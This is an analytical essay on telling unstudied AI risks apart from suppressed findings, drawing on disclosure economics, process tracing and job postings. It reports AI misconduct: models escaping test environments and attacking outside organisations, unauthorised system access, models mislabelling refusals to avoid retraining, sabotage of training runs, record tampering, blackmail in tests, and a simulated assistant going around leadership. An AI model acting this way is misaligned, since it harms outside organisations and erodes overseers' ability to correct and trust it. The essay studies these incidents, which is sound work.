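# How outsiders can tell whether an AI company never studied a risk or studied it and withheld the result

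## Two explanations for a company's silence about a risk

AI companies study the harm their products may do, but they publish only part of this work, in research papers, blog posts and the safety reports that accompany new models. Regulators, courts, journalists and academics mostly do not know how much is unpublished or what it covers. So when a company has published nothing about a risk, such as the risk that pupils who use its tutoring software learn less, outsiders have two obvious explanations. The company may never have studied the risk, or it may have studied it, disliked the result and withheld it.

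The public record is empty in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the company never studied the risk, someone has to require the research, or do it independently with access to the product. If the company has a result, someone has to require its release. A disclosure order produces nothing when the company never did the research. Requiring tests from a company that already has the answer duplicates the work and leaves the original result unpublished. Outside researchers are also affected because, as the 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* points out, they have to guess what the companies are doing before they choose their own projects. They may repeat finished work, or neglect an obvious question because they assume a company is already studying it.

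### Four states behind the same silence

A hypothetical company sells a tutoring chatbot to schools. Pupils who rely on the chatbot may get worse at solving problems alone, and the company has never published anything about this risk.

Perhaps nobody at the company ever compared pupils who use the tutor with pupils who do not. A product manager once wrote to a colleague that she wondered whether the children were learning anything, but nobody looked into it. This is an *unstudied risk*, meaning one the company has never systematically tested or studied, even if staff have worried about it.

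In another version of this example, a research team ran a trial in forty schools, and the tutored pupils did worse in an exam they sat without help. The communications department turned down the paper because of the headlines it would bring. The company then has a *suppressed finding*, a result it keeps from the public because it is unwelcome.

There are other possibilities besides those two states. Suppose the team ran its trial, but a third of the schools dropped out halfway, so the researchers stopped trusting the comparison and moved on to the next product release without writing anything up. The public cannot see the study, but nobody is hiding bad news. The study is *unpublished for other reasons*, a label that covers lack of time, weak methods, trade secrets and danger of misuse. Or suppose a researcher proposed the trial and a company lawyer talked her out of it because a bad result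 might surface in a lawsuit. That is an *avoided study*, one that the company did not begin, or stopped early, because someone expected an unwelcome result.

If a company avoids a study by never starting it, the risk remains unstudied. Avoidance has its own name because of the motive, which matters to anyone drafting a rule. A rule that only requires companies to publish results makes avoidance more attractive, because a company that runs no study has nothing to publish. Studies that stop partway are harder to classify, because some results usually exist by then. Plaintiffs suing Meta say it halted Project Mercury, a study of people who gave up Facebook, because of its early results, while Meta says the method was flawed.

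A suppressed finding and a study with weak methods can be just as hard to tell apart, because a study may be both weak and unwelcome. One way to apply the definitions is to ask whether the company would have released the same study, flaws included, if the result had been favourable. Suppose the trial with the missing schools had favoured the tutor. If the sales team would have quoted it to head teachers, weak methods are not the real reason for the silence. Outsiders can seldom know what the company would have done, but they can check how good the methods are in the favourable studies it published.

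### A warning on record

The New York Times reported a harder case on 29 September 2026 (Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman; also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the fuller text in DT Next, an Indian news outlet, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

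Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster". His reply, as printed, does not address the two employees' emails or the executives' answer. The reporters saw messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from employees they do not name. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright claims, which OpenAI denies.

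If the account is right, people at OpenAI had warned about the risk in writing. But the emails, as described, contain no measurement of how often models stray when nobody is watching closely, so the company had no result to withhold and "suppressed finding" is the wrong term. "Avoided study" is closer, but it would apply only if the executives had refused closer monitoring because they expected it to turn up bad news. The employees report that the motive was the release date, and the account contains no evidence that the executives expected bad news. Unless an email shows that they did, this case should be classified as a risk that people at the company warned about but did not study.

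The four terms describe what a company knows, and therefore what a disclosure order could uncover. In this instance, that would be correspondence but no study. The terms do not measure blame. An executive who presses on after a warning is more to blame than one whom nobody warned, and a court might well care more about the warning than about the absence of a study.

One complication is that OpenAI was running tests all the while, and tests leave records. DT Next also reports that a retrospective review at OpenAI found further instances of models reaching the internet without authorisation, which had gone undetected at the time. Before that review, the company may well have had the data without having the finding. It seems right to say that a company has a finding only once somebody there knows the answer, so unread logs do not count. This leaves a loophole, because a company can stay ignorant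 by choosing not to read what it has collected. If it does so because it fears what the logs contain, that is also an avoided study.

### Why a finished study may stay inside

When a company has studied a risk, its reasons for withholding the result can range from mundane to discreditable. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists many of them. Its author, then a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, searched for the companies' publication policies and questioned current and former staff.

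Most of the ordinary reasons for not publishing involve effort. Writing up a study for publication takes a lot of work, and teams under pressure to release products put internal use first. Much safety work is engineering that builds on published methods, and the people who do it may not think it is worth a paper. The post's guess is that reasons like these explain most unpublished safety research.

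Other work is risky to publish. A working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already on sale helps anyone who wants to misuse it, and some safety techniques would also make competitors' models more capable. A less familiar worry is that later models will be trained on papers describing AI misbehaviour and may learn to behave that way. The public might also misread early results. The post would allow a company to withhold these briefly while it checks them, which seems fair, but a company can present almost any unwelcome result as preliminary, and outsiders can't know when the delay began.

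The post calls the self-interested reasons "safety hoarding" and uses the term for two different things. One is keeping a good technique private. Corporate customers pay for reliability, so a company may want to be the only one that can offer it, or it may expect stricter laws and want a head start in complying with them. The post cites self-driving cars as a precedent. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in that industry and heard that companies treat safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. This may be bad for the public, but it is not suppression as defined here, because the company is keeping a welcome result for its own use. It belongs with trade secrets under "unpublished for other reasons".

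A company would suppress a result only if it were bad news, and the post offers two ways in which safety research can become bad news. A company may discover a safeguard that works but is too expensive to deploy, and publishing the result would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. Or the research may describe a problem that nobody has solved, which looks bad, and reviewers worried about publicity will be slow to approve it. As an example of candour bringing bad publicity, one commenter said that news articles vilified Claude after its maker, Anthropic, reported tests in which Claude blackmailed people. Another commenter blamed the way Anthropic had presented the behaviour.

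How often such motives decide the matter is unclear even to people who have worked inside. The post quotes several of them on OpenAI, and they do not agree:

- Calvin French-Owen, who wrote about his time there in July 2025, said that many people worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Most of this work went unpublished, he wrote, and OpenAI ought to release more of it.
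- Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity. He added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback and that a colleague attempting the same work might feel more pressure.
- Steven Adler, who has left, said that he did meet resistance, on a few different projects, to publishing research that draws attention to existential risk.
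- A former policy researcher, unnamed, described an approval process that had grown longer over the years, in which it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution.
- An unnamed former member of the technical staff recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, was mostly free to publish.

Part of the disagreement arises because French-Owen is talking about practical risks and Gao about existential ones. A company could easily publish most of the smaller body of work and little of the larger. Adler's experience is compatible with Gao's, given Gao's caveat. The policy researcher's remark is the most informative of the five because it describes a mechanism. If papers that offer a solution are easier to get approved, studies that found a problem but no fix will accumulate unpublished, even if no one ordered them withheld. Staff who learn this may also stop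 proposing such studies, so some would never be done. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research centres on a similar complaint, that unflattering results are hard to publish, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* relays from WIRED.

The post reports milder accounts from two Anthropic employees. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even where this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Two people speaking about their own employer are weak evidence, but if they are right, a gap in Anthropic's publication record would more often be due to the work of writing papers than a similar gap at OpenAI would.

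### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. According to the summary in *On closed-door AI safety research*, researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini, Google's main model, compare badly with its rivals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes the reported rules as a particular obstacle to work that could expose product weaknesses or reveal valuable techniques. DeepMind said at the time that it remained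 committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

The same review process can therefore leave a paper in either of two of the four states. A paper stopped because it contains a valuable technique is unpublished for other reasons, while one stopped because Gemini comes off badly is a suppressed finding. Outsiders see no paper in either case. For the first six months they also cannot tell a refusal from a delay, and they do not know when the six months end because they do not know when the researchers submitted the paper.

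The restrictions may predate the Financial Times report. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the tightening at DeepMind and OpenAI to around 2022, when they began to turn research into products, and gives the same two motives, to avoid alarming the public and to avoid helping competitors.

There is no known public report of a later change to DeepMind's publication rules, but Google has changed a rule about what former employees can say. In November 2026, the company said that contracts for new hires no longer forbid them to disparage it after they leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Existing contracts keep the clause, although an executive had told staff a few days earlier that Google would not enforce it against people who left. The change does not speed up the review of papers, but it matters here because former employees are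 among the few people who can tell outsiders that an unpublished study exists.

### Whether a study exists, and why it stayed inside

The *existence question* is whether anyone inside the company studied the risk at all. This is a question of fact that a dated protocol, a dataset or a passing remark by a former employee can largely answer. The *reason question* is why, if there was a study, the company did not publish the result. The answer depends on motives, often those of several people. For example, the researcher may have had no time to write the paper, the lawyer may have been nervous, and the product manager may have wanted a quiet launch. Each could honestly give a different explanation for the missing paper.

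Evidence that a company has an unpublished study is easily mistaken for evidence of why it didn't publish, and vice versa. French-Owen's statement that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished is general evidence that such work exists, but it doesn't explain why it wasn't published. DeepMind's review rules suggest what might happen to an unflattering study, but they don't show that any particular one was ever done. The most common mistake is to learn that a company holds an unpublished study and conclude that it suppressed the result, when the effort of publishing or weak methods might explain it just as well. The forum post on closed-door research avoids this mistake. Its author says they are confident that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but "much less confident on the reasons".

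## What silence alone can and cannot show

Until an outsider finds a document or a witness, the company's silence is the only evidence about whether a study exists. Around 1980, economists working on a similar problem asked what buyers should conclude about a seller who could describe a product's quality but chooses not to. Their first answer was that buyers should assume the worst. That answer rests on premises that seldom hold for AI companies, and silence is much harder to interpret when the most important one fails.

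### When everyone knows that the company has the result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the number.

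*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything.

Suppose that every company selling a tutoring chatbot has tested whether pupils learn less, and that everyone knows this. Suppose also that the findings range from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. If all the companies kept quiet, outsiders would assume each had an average finding, 0.5, so those with better findings would publish. The companies still silent would then average 0.25, and those above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, halves the average at each round until only a company with the worst possible finding has nothing to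 gain by publishing.

The argument works only if outsiders know that the finding exists and can check it once it is published. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is not. A company's assurance that its tutor is good for children is like the doctor's claim unless the company releases the data with it.

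Publication must also be free. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a course at Stanford, Smith shows that if publishing has a cost, c, the company publishes only findings above a threshold T, where T − c equals the average of the findings below T. On the scale from 0 to 1 this gives T = 2c, so with a cost of 0.1 the company withholds every finding below 0.2, even though everyone knows that the study took place. The company could truthfully say that publishing wasn't worth the cost, but it would have paid that cost for a better result, so these findings count as suppressed under the definitions used here.

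### When outsiders do not know whether a study exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the premise that outsiders know the company has the information. In his model, a manager may or may not have news, and a manager without news cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot assume that a silent firm is withholding the worst possible news. Some silent firms have nothing to report, so firms with bad news can stay silent without being identified. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and derived an equation for how bad news must be before a firm withholds it.

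Smith suggests that this framework suits drug development, where trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. It suits company earnings less well, because a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. Safety research at AI companies looks more like drug trials, because outsiders often can't tell whether a particular study has taken place, let alone when it finished.

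The model is easy to work through with the same scores. Let x be how reassuring a finding is, from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and let p be the chance that the company studied the risk. A company that has a finding publishes it if x is above some threshold t and otherwise keeps quiet. Silent companies are then of two kinds. A share 1 − p of all companies never studied the risk, and outsiders have no reason to expect anything but the average, 0.5, from them. A further share p·t studied it and withheld the result, and their findings average t/2. At the threshold a company gains nothing by either course, so t must equal what outsiders expect of a silent company:

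t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

This rearranges to:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) restates Jung and Kwon's general equation, which reduces to the same formula when all values of x are equally likely.

At p = 0.5, the solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Out of 100 companies, 50 never studied the risk, 29 publish a finding and 21 withhold one. Of the 71 silent companies, 21 studied the risk, so an outsider should put the chance that any one of them did at about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p. All the values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies study a given risk.

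| Chance that a company studied the risk (p) | Findings withheld below (t) | Silent companies that hold a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As p rises, companies withhold a smaller share of their findings, because silence looks more suspicious. But the number of companies with nothing to report falls faster, so a growing share of the silent companies are withholding a finding. In this version of the model, that share (the last column) equals 1 − √(1 − p), and it doesn't reach 50% until p reaches 75%.

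The answer therefore depends heavily on p, but Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that Dye assumes the market has a belief about p without explaining where that belief comes from. For AI companies, the belief has to come from outside the model, and it will differ from risk to risk. Calvin French-Owen's account of safety work at OpenAI is a reason to set p high there for the risks he named, such as hate speech, but it has no bearing on whether anyone there studied how much pupils learn.

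### Studies that stay inside for unrelated reasons

So far the assumption has been that companies withhold a finding only because it is bad. Suppose instead that 30% of studies go unpublished for reasons unrelated to the result, with p still at 0.5. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 never studied the risk and 150 have a study they would not have released whatever it found. The other 350 can choose whether to publish. Their threshold rises slightly, to 0.45, because silence now has more harmless explanations, and 156 of them withhold a bad finding.

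That leaves 806 silent companies. Of these, 62% never studied the risk, 19% have suppressed a study, and 19% have a study that is unpublished for other reasons.

Suppose an outsider proves that one of the silent companies did run a study. The 500 companies that never studied the risk can then be excluded, leaving 306. The chance of suppression rises from 19% to 51% (156 in 306), so the reason for the company's silence is still uncertain.

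The unpublished result is still probably bad. Of the 150 studies that went unpublished for unrelated reasons, about 67 also have findings below the threshold, because such findings are common. Adding these to the 156 gives a 73% chance that the study contains something the company would rather not publish. Someone who wants to know about the risk should therefore press for the study's release, even when it is too early to accuse the company of suppression.

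The 51% figure assumes that 30% of studies went unpublished for unrelated reasons. If only 10% did, proof that a study exists would raise the chance of suppression to 79%. If 60% did, the chance would be 24%. If *On closed-door AI safety research* is right that ordinary reasons explain most unpublished work, the lower estimates of suppression are closer to the truth.

### When some outsiders learn that a study exists

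An outsider who finds a convincing signature knows that the company has looked into a risk but doesn't know what it found. Similarly, in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1998), some investors may learn that a firm has received information but not what the information is. Dye shows that as they become more likely to learn this, the firm's threshold for disclosure falls, and it withholds fewer findings.

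Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, separate two opposing effects of better-informed outsiders. A company caught withholding fares badly, because outsiders know that its silence is deliberate. But a company that escapes detection fares better than it would if outsiders were less informed, because they reason that if there were a study, someone might have found it. The first effect is stronger for a wide range of distributions.

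In the example with p = 0.5 and no unrelated reasons for silence, the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.30 if outsiders have an even chance of discovering any study that exists. When a company withholds its finding, outsiders credit it with a finding of about 0.15 if they discover the study and about 0.45 if they don't.

Ebert and Schneider get the opposite result when they assume that outsiders who discover the study also learn what it found. Companies then disclose less as detection becomes more likely. A company caught withholding a finding of 0.4 gets credit for 0.4, the same as if it had published, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether anyone finds out. With the same even chance of detection, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.45. A leak of the whole study therefore puts less pressure on companies to publish than a reliable sign that the study exists, at least in a model where nobody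 punishes concealment itself.

Penalties for withholding don't always increase disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) finds that, over a wide range of assumptions, a seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding rise. In the model, the damages go to buyers, who will pay more for an undescribed product if they expect compensation later, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the state would not have that side effect, though a duty to disclose might still discourage companies from testing.

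A company's reply to outside research can also reveal what it knew. Jung and Kwon argue that if investors learn bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that things are better than feared, the managers must have been withholding it. Suppose a company is withholding a finding of 0.3, where higher is better, and university researchers publish a study that makes people expect 0.1. The company now gains by releasing its own result. This shows that the company withheld the result only if its study is older than the outside one. Otherwise, the company may have done the research in response.

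Outside reports can also be wrong. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) model news about a firm that may be real or fake and is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed. The simple threshold then disappears, because the model has no equilibrium in which the manager always treats the same finding the same way. Outsiders therefore can't use a fixed rule to interpret the firm's response to a rumour.

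### How much a signature should change the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. This is Bayes' theorem, which Milgrom uses to define good and bad news.

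A company that never studied the risk and one that suppressed its finding are both certain to be silent, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In the example of the 1,000 companies, the odds of suppression against no study are 156 to 500 both before and after anyone checks whether the company has published. Silence rules out only the possibility that the company published a finding. Anyone who finds a company's silence damning is relying on a prior belief that the company must have studied the risk.

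A signature can change the odds that a study exists because its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Suppose the maker of the tutoring chatbot asks schools for pupils' exam results. Perhaps 60% of companies that ran a trial would do this, compared with 10% of companies that didn't, which might want the results for sales brochures. The likelihood ratio is then 6 in favour of a study. Among the 806 silent companies, about 184 with a study and 50 without one would ask for results. An outsider who sees the request should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a study from 38% to 79%.

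A request for the exam results doesn't help distinguish a company that buried the finding from one whose researchers ran out of time. Both were equally likely to make the request, so the ratio between those two explanations is still 1. The chance of suppression rises from 19% to 40% only because it is now less likely that the company never did a study.

The result also depends on how often companies that never ran a trial ask schools for exam results. If half of them do, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and the chance of a study rises only from 38% to 42%. A journalist who hears about the request can't tell which ratio applies without knowing what other companies do.

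### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists face a similar problem when they use process tracing, a method for explaining a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, from documents and testimony. Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), classified evidence by what finding it, or failing to find it, shows about a proposed explanation. David Collier refined the scheme in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). Two of their tests are especially useful here.

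A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the area on the day of the murder, but many other people were there too. If the tutoring company suppressed a trial in which its pupils did worse, it must have had results from work that pupils did without the chatbot. The claim fails if the company never had such results, but having them would support it only slightly, because companies collect exam results for other purposes.

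In a *smoking-gun test*, finding the evidence all but proves the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly, since most guilty suspects are not found holding the gun. A message from the communications department rejecting the paper because of the headlines it would bring would be a smoking gun for suppression, but few outsiders will see such a message even if one exists.

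Both tests are likelihood ratios with the extremes pushed apart. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds if found | Effect if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the company had results from unaided work | 95% | 40% | multiplied by 2.4 | divided by 12 |
| Smoking gun: the message about headlines | 10% | 0.2% | multiplied by 50 | multiplied by 0.9 |

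A dated trial protocol with a completed dataset all but proves that a study took place. It doesn't establish why the company didn't publish, because there must have been a study whether the company suppressed the finding or merely abandoned the work.

Most signs visible from outside are weaker evidence than either test. Van Evera calls such evidence "straws in the wind". Several can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent, so three newspaper articles based on the same former employee count as one piece of evidence.

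### Companies that publish bad news

The disclosure models assume that a company withholds a finding because it is bad, but Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news. He cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard models can't account for how often firms forecast poor results. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if the news comes out late.

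Anthropic is a useful test case because it has published a good deal that reflects badly on its own product. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on its alignment blog in July 2026, looked for serious misbehaviour by AI models from six companies in invented workplaces, with another AI model playing their coworkers.

One experiment asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and the graders were told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers. Reversing the stated consequence cut the error rate of one of the five, Claude Opus 4.8, from 74% to 3%. This result is unwelcome for a company that sells Claude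 as trustworthy, and more so for one that uses AI models to check other AI models.

In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant called Atlas inside a fictional Anthropic safety team. The team was about to announce that a new model resisted a known method of bypassing its safeguards when Atlas found an older test that the model had failed. Leadership reviewed the evidence and told Atlas to drop the matter. After the launch, the evaluator resigned and the folder disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors but was blocked. It then gave a junior employee evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies.

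Some of the study's results favored Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, while no Claude model did so. In a fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures, because they searched for scenarios that made particular models fail, and the grading experiment used refusals that Claude was especially likely to defend. Still, a company that simply withheld bad findings would have had good reason to drop the grading experiment.

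According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026), reporters who read the transcripts found that the executive who overruled Atlas was a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The 14,000-word post leaves out Amodei's name and says only that Atlas appealed to "leadership". Anthropic had not responded to the Bureau's request for comment when the article was published.

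The post omitted the name but did not suppress the finding. It describes the behaviour and the order to stop, and Anthropic released the transcripts in which the reporters found the name. The researchers may have thought the name irrelevant, or someone may have wanted to avoid the headline that the Bureau then wrote. The published record doesn't show which. The case does show that outsiders can much more easily tell whether a result exists when a company releases its raw material, since the reporters didn't need a leak or a former employee.

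A more serious difficulty is that the study may not have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company called Ordinary Wisdom, told the Bureau that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive to say LLMs are very dangerous", because it presents itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger. Willison (2026) gives this some support. It quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail tests Anthropic had reported earlier was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

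That aim is compatible with honest research, but it changes which findings the company would see as bad news. The worked example used x to measure how reassuring a finding is, and assumed that companies prefer reassuring ones. A company that argues for caution about AI may be glad to publish a vivid simulation of misconduct, particularly one that also implicates its competitors. The same company might be much less willing to publish evidence that its product leaves paying customers worse off. Its candour about simulated misconduct is therefore weak evidence that it would be candid about harm to customers.

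In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later reported a fourth incident, explaining that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company seems to gain little from admitting to such intrusions beyond a reputation for openness, but keeping quiet was also risky because the affected organisations might have discovered them. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, the first announcement left out the fourth incident because nobody had found it, and an outsider who assumed suppression would have been wrong.

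The model can include companies that publish whatever they find. If half of all companies do this, with p = 0.5 and no unrelated reasons for silence, the chance that a silent company is withholding something falls from 29% to 18%. But the other half become slightly more secretive. Their threshold for publishing rises from 0.41 to 0.45, because outsiders are readier to believe that a silent company has nothing to report. A company with a record of publishing unwelcome results deserves a lower estimate when it is silent about similar risks. Applying that lower estimate to its competitors would only make it easier for them to withhold.

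## Job postings for research that never appears

Companies that publish little of their research still have to recruit researchers, and they mostly do it in public. Suppose the maker of the tutoring chatbot advertises for someone to measure how well pupils solve problems without it, then publishes nothing on the subject for two years. The researcher may have found something bad, but the lack of publication doesn't prove it.

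That conclusion depends on several events that outsiders mostly can't see. The company has to fill the job, and the new researcher has to work on the advertised question instead of being moved to product work. The study has to produce a result before the outsider stops waiting, and the outsider has to look for it in the right places.

Suppose the company fills 75% of such jobs, 80% of the people it hires work on the advertised question, and 70% of those finish a study within two years. The chance that the posting led to a finished study is then 42%, or 28% if the company fills only half of these jobs. Even a finished study may be unpublished because its methods were weak. A posting does show that someone at the company intended to study the risk, so the company can't later claim that nobody had thought of it. But it is much weaker evidence of a study than a dated protocol.

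### What hiring pages reveal

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, show that a careful reader can learn a lot from job postings. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, they counted the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind by type in early March 2026 and read the descriptions for clues about each company's plans. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic (31% of openings) and OpenAI (28%). Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

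Those percentages don't measure how much research the companies do. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research on all subjects. A company's research share also falls if it doubles its sales recruitment, even if it keeps all its researchers.

The analysis is more convincing about products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One involved cameras for a battery-powered portable product, another involved running AI models on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Few other products would need all three roles, and the public will eventually see whether the device goes on sale. But a biologist at an AI company could do many things, and no product launch will show whether she ran a particular study.

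Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. They also found it hard to tell whether a role extended existing work or started something new, so they consider postings most informative about new ventures. By the same reasoning, a company's first posting for someone to study a risk is more informative than its tenth.

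### How many advertised jobs go unfilled

The most widely quoted figure comes from Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software. Quartz reports that Greenhouse classed 18% to 22% of jobs as "ghost jobs", which employers published without any hiring activity. According to Fortune (2025), almost 70% of the companies using the platform posted at least one in the second quarter of 2024.

Fortune goes further than the data when it calls these listings fake. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes the Greenhouse figure as the share of listings with no hiring activity in a given quarter, and an employer may fill a job in summer that was idle in spring. The SHRM article also mentions slow searches, jobs reserved for internal candidates and ads that employers forgot to take down.

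Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure with a different method. He collected 269,347 English-language reviews that candidates had written about their job interviews on the website Glassdoor. He used ChatGPT to label whether some of the reviews suggested a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. He estimates that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs, with higher rates in specialised fields and larger firms. He acknowledges that he can't verify from the reviews that any particular advertisement was a ghost job.

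The two figures may count mostly different jobs, so their similarity may not confirm either one. Ng's reviewers described interviews, while Greenhouse counted listings with no hiring activity. If the two groups overlap little, the true total is higher than either figure.

Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) gives a bleaker estimate, that fewer than half of job postings in the United States lead to a hire. It bases this on the number of hires per posting, which fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. But this ratio falls when an employer advertises the same vacancy twice, even if the job is filled, and rises when employers hire without advertising. Revelio Labs' *When Job Postings Don't Mean Hires* reports nearly seven new IT project managers for every posting in the second half of 2021.

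None of these studies covers AI companies separately. A reasonable working assumption is that at least one in five research postings, and perhaps as many as half, lead to no hire. Ng's results for specialised jobs at large firms are a reason to avoid the low end of that range, although the salaries at AI companies should make the jobs easier to fill.

### Postings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

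In January, Konrad (2026) pointed to one posting from Anthropic and one from OpenAI in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* Later that year, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, in areas from explosives to nuclear weapons. A spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems, and that the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates.

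Most of these jobs are not research posts, and their titles don't reliably show which ones are. Of the two jobs Konrad found, OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* would mainly involve building and testing safeguards against misuse. Despite its title, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) has duties that include designing tests of what AI models can do in those fields.

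Two other postings more clearly involve studying a risk. The person hired for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role would design tests of dangerous capabilities and be responsible for their scientific validity. Anthropic (2026) wanted a biological safety research scientist to run similar tests on new models and help build systems that detect misuse.

Other roles apply the results or set the rules. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* decides how models should answer questions about, for example, pathogens. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) reads real conversations and judges whether a user is doing legitimate chemistry or planning harm. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* is closer to research. The specialist leads attempts to misuse the models and runs a scheme that rewards outsiders who find weaknesses. The findings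 go into leadership briefings and follow-up work, and the job description doesn't mention publication.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Marketing Brew found several OpenAI job postings for people to explain the company's safety work to the public. OpenAI later removed one of them. The postings suggest that OpenAI has safety work to describe, but they don't show which risks it has studied. OpenAI did not respond to Marketing Brew's request for comment.

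The two research postings also list where results should appear. OpenAI's lists evaluation cards, capability reports and contributions to system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's lists model cards, which are its equivalent of system cards, along with blog posts and policy documents. Neither lists academic papers, so someone who searched only journals would find nothing even if the work had gone as planned.

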